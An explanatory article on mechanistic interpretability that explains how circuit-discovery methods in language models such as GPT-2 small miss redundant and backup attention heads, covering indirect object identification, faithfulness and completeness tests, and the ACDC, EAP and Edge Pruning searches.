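# What minimal circuits leave out: redundant and backup mechanisms in language models

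## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to call one minimal?

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Developers design the training process but do not specify what the model learns from it, so anyone who wants to know how the model arrives at an answer has to examine its internals after training. For a language model, researchers usually pick out a few components, switch off all the others, and check that the behaviour remains.

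Searching only for a small working circuit can leave out backup components, because the circuit works without them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence. Some components did little of this work until the researchers removed the ones that normally did it, and then they took over.

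### Components and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of layers arranged along a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

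The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. An MLP layer transforms the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns it as the next token. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, and "9.6" stands for head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

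Components communicate by adding to the residual stream, and this is enough to make redundancy possible. Two heads can add much the same thing, and a later head can read what an earlier head wrote and produce a different output when that contribution is missing.

Researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in that graph. The number of parts in a circuit depends on what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues count attention heads, and their circuit has 26. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts edges, and GPT-2 small has 2,041 in total if each head and each MLP layer is one unit.

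Testing whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour requires a way to measure that behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the main wrong answer, here "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

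Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure, the difference between the two names' scores, more than the alternatives. A component that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference, and each component's contribution to the residual stream affects it roughly in proportion. However, the difference can rise either because a component raised the right answer's score or because an intervention lowered the wrong one's.

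### Switching parts off

Ablating a component, or knocking it out, means replacing its output and seeing what changes. The experimenter has to choose what to replace the output with.

Zero ablation sets the output of a component, such as head 9.6, to all zeros. This is simple, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant background. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences with the same structure but different names. This average still carries the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. Interchange ablation uses the head's output from one other input, such as a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie. Mueller and colleagues favour this option because the component then takes only values that it actually produces on some text. Researchers often repeat interchange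 ablation with many other inputs and average the effects. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that this is quite different from inserting one average output.

Whether a circuit "works" always depends on how the rest of the model is switched off. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models of three to four billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. When they kept 67 chosen heads active at the final position and replaced the other heads' outputs there with averages over ordinary text, the behaviour vanished, and keeping 67 random heads instead did no worse. When the replacements came from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger set of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's preference for the right label and clearly beat a random set.

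Interchange also works in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", where the answer is "Paris".

- Noising spoils one component in a normal run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt, but one head outputs what it computed for the Louvre. If "Rome" loses its lead, the model needed that head.
- Denoising restores one component in a spoiled run: the model processes the Louvre prompt, but one head outputs what it computed for the Colosseum. If "Rome" comes back, that head was enough to restore the answer.

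Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, so they can identify different components in the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron works only because its restored value already reflects the head's output, so a component that is "sufficient" in this sense may still depend on others.

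### Faithfulness and completeness

Let M be the full model and C a circuit inside it. Write F(C) for the average logit difference over the test sentences with everything outside C knocked out, and F(M) for the same average in the intact model. The faithfulness gap is

|F(M) − F(C)|

and a circuit is faithful when the gap is small. For the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues the gap was 0.46, which is 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

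Mueller and colleagues prefer a ratio. They subtract from both F(C) and F(M) the score of the model with every component ablated, then divide the circuit's result by the full model's. A ratio of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. The ratio can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model.

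Faithfulness measures how much a circuit can do alone. It does not measure how much the intact model depends on that circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is gone, as *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel, either of which is enough on its own. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 with both running and still 3 with just one. Then F(C₁) = F(M) = 3, the faithfulness gap is zero, and C₁ looks like a perfect account of the model even though it describes only half of it.

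Their remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and compare them again. Take a set K of parts of the circuit and remove it from both. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and a circuit is complete if this score stays small for every possible K. In the example, let K be all of C₁. The circuit without K is empty and scores about 0, while the model without K still has C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is 3, as large as the behaviour itself.

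Testing every possible K is impractical. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Others have used a single test. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) remove the entire circuit from the model and check that performance collapses, which comes close to testing only the case where K is all of C. This takes less compute and is less thorough, but it still identifies incomplete circuits that would pass a faithfulness test. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an experiment with 16 prompts styled as children's stories, 14 of the circuits reached at least 95 per cent faithfulness with 20 neurons each. Removing those neurons cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold for only 11 of the 16. For some prompts much of the probability remained, a sign that other pathways supported the same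 word.

### Two senses of "minimal"

The word "minimal" has two common senses in this literature, and they can pull in opposite directions.

In one sense, a minimal circuit is the faithful circuit with the fewest parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use "minimal" this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They set a target for performance on a task and prune the model to the smallest circuit that reaches it. In the example above, C₁ alone and C₂ alone are both minimal in this sense.

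In the other sense, a circuit is minimal when it has no useless part. Wang and colleagues use this criterion, which is more lenient than it sounds. A part v counts as useful if there is some set K of other circuit parts such that removing v makes a large difference to F once K has been removed. C₁ and C₂ together therefore form a minimal circuit, because every part of C₁ matters once C₂ is gone, and vice versa. This circuit is twice the size of the smallest faithful one because it includes the redundant parts.

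This conditional usefulness is also a weaker requirement than necessity in the intact model. In one of the models that Gao and Gao studied, removing any single head lowered a score of about 1.3 by at most 0.14, but removing twenty heads together lowered it by 0.74. A rule that kept only individually indispensable heads would keep few of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) sets out a range of formal definitions, while much published work, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, claims only that its circuit is sufficient, not that it is the smallest.

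Researchers have good reasons to want small circuits. Hadad and colleagues describe it as a common convention that smaller circuits count as more interpretable, and a person can follow a small enough circuit from end to end. For example, Gao and colleagues trained models with most of their connections set to zero, and in one of them they found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a quoted string with the matching quotation mark. Understanding circuits like this one took the team roughly a researcher-day each.

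Small circuits can also be checked more thoroughly. Senthil Kumar notes that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs, few enough to test them all, whereas one of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets. Shrinking a circuit reduces its accuracy, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging size and accuracy together: 80 per cent of the performance from 1 per cent of the components is more impressive than 90 per cent from 10 per cent. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and it favours removing any component whose loss does not lower the faithfulness score.

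### Parallel redundancy and dormant backups

A faithfulness test can fail to miss a component for two quite different reasons.

Parallel redundancy means that two or more components do the same job at once in the undamaged network, as C₁ and C₂ do. It is like wearing both a belt and braces, where both hold the trousers up and either would be enough. Measuring each component's contribution in a normal run would show both contributing.

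A dormant backup is a component that does little in the undamaged network but steps in when the primary component, the one that normally does the job, is removed. It is like a hospital's emergency generator, which supplies almost no power until the mains fail. Measurements of a normal run give little hint of a dormant backup. It shows up only after an ablation, as part of what researchers call self-repair, in which later components change and partly restore the output. The standard example is the late-acting heads in GPT-2 small.

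Dormant backups can also make primary components look unimportant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Removing her throw doesn't change whether the bottle breaks, even though her throw broke it. In the same way, knocking out a primary component may change the output very little because a backup takes over, and a researcher who ranks components by such changes may wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

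The case for including a redundant part in an explanation is stronger when the model uses that part than when it is an unused backup. Wang and colleagues want C₁ and C₂ in the circuit because the model uses both, a reason that doesn't apply to a backup that, like a spare generator, has never been switched on. When researchers cut a circuit down to the fewest parts that still reproduce a behaviour, which redundant and backup parts do they lose, and why? Is an explanation without those parts wrong about the model, or does it only leave out what happens when something in the model breaks?

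## How were backup heads found, and what does the smaller circuit lack?

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while checking a circuit that already seemed to work. They had traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. To make sure they hadn't missed any heads that supply the name, they removed the three they knew about, and the model still favoured "Mary" almost as strongly as before.

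### The task and the tracing method

One simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To find out whether GPT-2 small does something like this, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random first names, places and objects. Some sentences mention the giver first, and others mention the recipient first.

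They also made a counterpart for each sentence, with the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. They computed the averages for their mean ablations from these counterparts. Averages over the original sentences would have been a poor replacement because they still carry the information that some name occurs twice, one of the clues the model needs.

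The circuit contains only attention heads, and the MLP layers kept running in all the main experiments. In a side experiment, knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between words but leaves out what the MLP layers do to that information.

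To find the heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using what they call path patching, a form of noising that corrupts one connection instead of a whole component. For example, it can measure how much head 9.9 directly affects the output.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and record what every head produces.
2. Run the original sentence again, but take head 9.9's output from the counterpart and hold every other head at its original output.
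3. Measure the change in the logit difference, and average it over a few hundred pairs of sentences.

The swap can't affect any later head, so any change comes from head 9.9 itself. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, Wang and colleagues used the same technique to find the heads that feed into those, and so on back to the early layers.

### From the repeated name to the answer

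In the circuit's first step, duplicate-token heads (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first, which means they copy most of their information from that position. Their output signals that the name has occurred before, and where.

Induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) produce the same signal less directly. Earlier in the network, previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 copy information about each token to the next position, so the position of "went" contains information about the "John" before it. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to that position. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated phrase, which here would mean predicting "went". In this circuit, their output instead points to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not establish how.

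Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, John) then carry the signal to the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next word. From there they attend mostly to the second "John". An attention head determines where to copy from by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. The S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from John by changing their queries to match "John" less well.

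Their signal has two parts, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. With both parts intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the name part reduced it to 1.77, and reversing the position part reduced it to −0.99. With both reversed it was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". A simple sum fits these results well:

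logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is the position part and t is the name part, each equal to 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. The position part has more than twice the effect of the name part. It comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs caused at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads.

Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, produce the answer. At the last word, they attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to, which is mostly "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John". Wang and colleagues also checked that these heads copy names in general. They took the model's internal vector for each of many names, passed it through each head's weights as though the head attended only to that name, and counted how often the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was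 there more than 95 per cent of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower the score of the name they attend to, which makes "Mary" a less likely answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is a form of hedging, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also supports both labels. Its method, which works from a head's weights, classed all three name movers as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them.

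If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough effort, someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

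### Eight heads take over

Every class of head described so far has at least two members, which suggests that the model does the same job in several places. But Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. Heads that behave differently across ordinary text can look alike on one narrow kind of sentence, so they are more likely to seem redundant when researchers study a single task.

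Knocking out all three name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these heads had the largest direct effect in favour of the right answer.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that the name now came mainly from heads that had favoured "Mary" only slightly before the knockout. The original search could not have revealed this, because path patching holds all the other heads at their normal outputs. This makes a head's direct effect easy to measure but stops other heads from compensating.

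Wang and colleagues named eight of these the backup name movers. They took the heads that belonged to no other class and whose effect after the knockout exceeded 2 per cent. They describe the selection as arbitrary, and report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Before the knockout, the eight did rather different things:

- Four heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behaved much like name movers.
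- Two heads (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both.
- One head (11.2) attended more to the first "John" and copied that.
- One head (9.7) attended to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying that name, but an appendix describes it as lowering the name's score.

So only half of the eight resemble spare name movers. The two that copied both names would have been especially hard to notice, since raising both scores equally leaves the logit difference unchanged. Some of these heads already helped a little in the undamaged model, so "dormant" is only approximate. A head that is a backup for one task can also be active in another. When Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of random tokens repeated twice, most of the regular, negative and backup name movers affected its prediction of the next token.

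The eight heads do not account for the whole recovery. After the knockout, the negative heads suppressed "Mary" less, and head 10.7 even began to promote it. Some of the recovery probably comes from outside the circuit. In an appendix table, Wang and colleagues report that removing the name movers from the circuit running alone, with its backups in place, lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, a loss of 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the full model.

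Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, while removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

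### A smaller circuit with a better score

With the backups included, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. This count is the total of the heads that Wang and colleagues name in their full paper. The count is 28 in both their workshop abstract and the abstract in the ICLR conference listing, so the listing probably kept the number from an earlier draft.

To see what the extra heads contributed, Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a 13-head version they call naive. The naive circuit omits the backup heads, the negative heads, and three "fuzzy" heads, which resemble the duplicate-token and induction heads but have less clear-cut attention.

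| Class | Heads in the 26-head circuit | Heads in the naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.1, 3.0 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | none |

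The naive circuit is more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's (about 3 per cent), while the 26-head circuit's is off by 0.46 (13 per cent). A researcher who wanted the smallest faithful circuit would prefer the naive one because it is both smaller and more faithful, and would not learn that the backup heads exist.

Much of the naive circuit's advantage probably comes from errors that cancel out. The negative heads lower the score, and without them the 26-head circuit reaches 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the full model. Also removing head 5.9, one of the fuzzy heads, which raise the score, brings it down from 4.07 to 3.33. The naive circuit leaves out both kinds of head and scores close to the full model. Since it differs from the larger circuit in three ways, its gap of 0.1 does not show how dropping the backups alone affects faithfulness.

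The size of the gap is uncertain. A gap of 0.46 implies that the 26-head circuit scores 3.10, but the appendix table gives 2.62, which would roughly double the gap to 0.94.

The score also depends on the choice of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by retesting the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This leaves in place connections between the circuit's heads that are not part of the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads straight to the name movers. In a post with the same title, Miller and colleagues report that removing those connections too raised the average score from 87 per cent of the model's logit difference to nearly 150 per cent.

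Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied enormously between sentences, with some above 10,000 per cent, so an average can look reasonable even though few sentences score close to 100. The score also depended on how many sentences were averaged for each mean ablation. They could reproduce the 87 per cent with averages over only about four sentences, and larger samples gave higher scores. Given this much variation, a difference of 0.36 between the two circuits' gaps is weak evidence that either circuit describes the model better.

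### Removing the same heads from circuit and model

The two circuits differ more clearly on the completeness test. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model. They chose K at random, by taking a whole class of heads, or by searching for the sets that produced the largest gap between the circuit's score and the model's.

Suppose K is the three name movers. With them knocked out, the full model keeps a logit difference of about 3.4 because other heads take over. The naive circuit contains no backups, so it has no head left that is dedicated to copying a name to the end of the sentence. Someone who trusted the naive circuit would wrongly predict that this knockout destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that the full model scored much higher than the naive circuit under both random and class-wise knockouts.

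The 26-head circuit did much better. Wang and colleagues describe every incompleteness score from the random and class-wise knockouts as small, which at first suggested to them that the circuit was complete. (The backups also passed the study's minimality test, since each made some difference once enough other heads were removed.) But the match looks looser in the appendix table, where the circuit without its name movers scores 2.11, about 1.3 below the full model after the same knockout.

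The third way of choosing K produced high incompleteness scores for both circuits. The search starts with an empty set and adds one head at a time, each time choosing the head with the largest effect from a small random sample of those remaining. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times and found sets for which the 26-head circuit's incompleteness score reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The naive circuit's worst scores were similarly large.

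With K removed, the 26-head circuit and the model differ by 3.09, which is almost the whole of the behaviour. Only the heads outside the circuit distinguish the two at that point, so some of those heads must matter a great deal once K is gone. The true worst case could be higher, since ten searches cover very few of the possible sets.

It is hard to say what is missing because the damaging sets mix heads from different classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Another combines one name mover with both negative heads, an S-inhibition head, an induction head and a previous-token head. The effect of removing only the name movers is easy to understand because similar heads take over their job. Wang and colleagues have no such explanation for the mixed sets and left them for future work.

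The eight backup heads fix the naive circuit's most predictable failure, which occurs when a whole class of heads is removed, but the circuit is still incomplete. The estimate of how much is still missing depends on how strict the test is. Variengien, a co-author of the study, later applied causal scrubbing, which lets information from the real sentence travel only along the paths specified in the explanation and feeds every other path data from a sentence with different names. The 26-head circuit kept 50 per cent of the logit difference in one version of this test and 22 per cent in another.

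These results were very noisy, with standard deviations larger than the averages. Variengien attributes the drop from 87 per cent partly to the harsher ablation and partly to keeping only the named paths, which removes the extra connections that the original test had left running. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit remains one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a good way to describe them briefly.

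## Why does a search for the smallest circuit drop redundant paths?

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by hand, after they knocked out three heads together and the behaviour persisted. Many researchers now use automatic searches, which usually test one connection at a time. These searches can drop redundant parts even when they are active in the undamaged model, as an example with two inputs shows.

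### A calculation with two inputs

Suppose two heads send signals a and b to a later component, whose output is

output = min(1, a + b)

The component adds the signals and caps the sum at 1. In a normal run, a and b are both 1, so the output is 1. Ablating a head sets its signal to 0.

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. A test that removes one head at a time therefore scores each head as zero, even though together they produce the whole output.

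The gradient has the same problem. It measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. If a falls from 1 to 0.99, the sum is still well above 1 and the output doesn't change. The gradient is zero for both inputs, so neither gets any credit.

A greedy search tests parts one at a time and permanently removes each one whose removal causes only a small loss. If it tests a first, the output stays at 1 without a, so the search removes it. Removing b would then lower the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps b. The search keeps whichever input it tests last, and the resulting circuit is perfectly faithful at half the size.

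Denoising starts from the spoiled run, where both signals and the output are 0. Restoring either a or b alone raises the output to 1, so denoising finds both heads.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built this example into a one-layer transformer with two heads and tried three search methods on it. Their own greedy method, ACDC, kept one head. A gradient-based method kept neither, and a method that learns which parts to keep kept one head along with some parts that did nothing. They thought there were many easy fixes, but that explaining real language models was more urgent.

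### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues turned this example into a general account. They consider any component that receives input from two or more others, and ask how its effect on the output changes when some of those inputs are ablated. They distinguish three patterns:

- In an AND gate, the component has its effect only if every input is present. Ablating any one of them nearly eliminates the effect.
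- In an OR gate, the component keeps its effect as long as at least one input is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. Ablating one reduces the effect substantially, and ablating all of them eliminates it.

The two-input example is an OR gate. Similar formulas give the other two gates, and the table below shows what happens when noising or denoising changes one input at a time.

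| Gate | Output in normal run | After noising one input | Output in spoiled run | After denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR: min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER: a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising corrupts one input while the others still work. It finds every input of an AND gate, because the gate fails if any one is missing, but it misses the inputs of an OR gate, which still works with those that remain. Denoising restores one input while the others stay corrupted, which is enough for an OR gate to work but not an AND gate. Both methods find the inputs of an ADDER gate. Heimersheim and Nanda had already made this argument for AND and OR gates, and they suggested thinking of backup heads as OR gates that compensate only partially.

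Chen and colleagues use these definitions to work out what the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness must contain. It has every AND edge and every ADDER edge, because leaving out any input to those gates weakens the output. It has exactly one edge from each OR gate, because the output stays the same as long as one input remains, and leaving out the others makes the circuit smaller.

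The search drops spare edges because its goal is to find the smallest faithful circuit, and a circuit without them is smaller and still faithful. Even a perfect search with unlimited computing time would drop them.

Completeness has the opposite requirement. Chen and colleagues test it by removing the whole circuit from the model. If the circuit has b but not a, removing it does no damage, so a complete circuit needs every OR edge. It needs only one edge from each AND gate, because removing that edge disables the gate. A circuit that is both faithful and complete needs every edge of all three kinds.

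The smallest faithful circuit is also not unique, since it can keep any one of an OR gate's input edges. Ten OR gates with two inputs each would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small and faithful circuits, which is one way a single task can yield very different circuits.

### How three kinds of search treat an OR gate

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) is the best-known greedy search. Conmy and colleagues designed it to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand.

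1. Start with the whole model as the circuit and choose a threshold.
2. Take the components one by one, starting at the output and working back towards the input.
3. For each edge into a component, replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and measure how much further the circuit's predictions move from the full model's.
4. If the increase is below the threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

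The usual measure in step 3 is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

ACDC keeps only one input of an OR gate, as in the calculation above, and the order in which it tests them determines which one. By default it tests later layers before earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. If heads 10.1 and 10.6 were interchangeable, it would discard 10.6 and keep 10.1, even though heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on one real task, predicting repeated text.

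On another task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, a total this large because Conmy and colleagues count a head's queries, keys and values separately. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that ACDC adds few irrelevant edges, but not that it finds all the relevant ones.

A recent review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), nevertheless credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for this task and for indirect object identification. Conmy and colleagues claim less. On indirect object identification, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

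Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to avoid testing every edge separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the normal prompt and once on the corrupted one, then make one backward pass to compute all the gradients. Each edge gets the score

score = (corrupted value − normal value) × gradient

EAP ranks the edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top k. In the two-input example, the score is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0 for both a and b. Both edges therefore rank last, and the circuit may lose the whole OR gate. This hurts faithfulness as well as completeness, because without a and b the output is 0 instead of 1.

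EAP's scores are rough estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only about 27 per cent of the variation in the measured effects of patching. More accurate scores would still miss the OR gate's inputs, because EAP scores each edge while all the others are in place, and removing a or b alone changes nothing.

Where the gradient is measured also matters. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version of EAP that uses integrated gradients to make circuits more faithful. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal inputs. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1 in the example, the gradient is 1 until they reach one half and 0 after that, so the average gives each half the credit. Chen and colleagues tested only the original version of EAP.

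Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1. The edge carries its normal value at 1, the corrupted value at 0, and a mixture in between. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the circuit towards a target size. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

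In the two-input example, setting one mask to 1 is enough to produce the full output. Raising the other mask increases the penalty without improving the output, so training tends to keep only one edge. The masks' starting values influence which one.

Unlike ACDC and EAP, Edge Pruning optimises all the edges together, and it is better at finding small faithful circuits. On indirect object identification, its circuit with 98.8 per cent of the edges removed was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8 per cent removed. With 200 examples, the three methods produced equally small circuits. ACDC took over five hours, and its circuit had a KL divergence of 0.92 from the full model. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and reached 0.25, while EAP took 21 seconds and reached 3.47. EAP may have done poorly partly because it loses whole OR gates. Edge Pruning's better optimisation does not help it keep redundant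 edges, because its objective rewards dropping them.

Bhaskar and colleagues removed single edges from both the circuit and the full model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges that made no difference to the model made a small difference to the circuit. One possible explanation they offer is that the model has backups that the circuit lacks. They advise checking any conclusion from a circuit against the full model.

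Chen and colleagues repeated the small-transformer test with all three types of gate, running each method with noising and then with denoising. The table shows which inputs each method found.

| Method | OR gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | AND gate, noising | AND gate, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one | both | both | one |
| EAP | neither | both | both | neither |
| Edge Pruning | one | both | both | one |

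### Combining noising and denoising

Ablating components in every possible combination would find every OR gate, but a model with N components has 2ᴺ combinations. Chen and colleagues instead propose running each search in both directions, noising and denoising, which at most doubles the computing time. For ACDC, they sum the changes from the two directions and compare the total with the threshold, so an OR input that scores 0 from noising and 1 from denoising is kept. For EAP they add the two gradient estimates, and for Edge Pruning they train two sets of masks separately and average them.

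Comparing the two directions also gives a way to label edges. An edge is labelled AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues took pairs of edges in GPT-2 small that fed the same component and had the same label. They measured how much effect the component still had on the output in the indirect object identification task, using KL divergence, with both edges kept, with only one kept, and with neither kept.

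| Label | Both edges kept | One edge kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0 |

One OR edge has almost as much effect as two, one AND edge has almost none, and one ADDER edge has about half. Part of this pattern follows from the labelling, because an edge gets the OR label only if noising left it out, and noising leaves out edges whose removal changes little. Still, the results show that real components in GPT-2 small can behave much like the idealised gates.

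Chen and colleagues then tested completeness on indirect object identification, the task with years, and a grammar task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves" rather than "herself". They compared circuits with equal numbers of edges, from 100 to 5,000, so that the combined method could not score higher just by keeping more edges. The table shows how much removing a 1,000-edge circuit for indirect object identification changed the model's predictions. A larger number means a more complete circuit.

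| Method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| EAP | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

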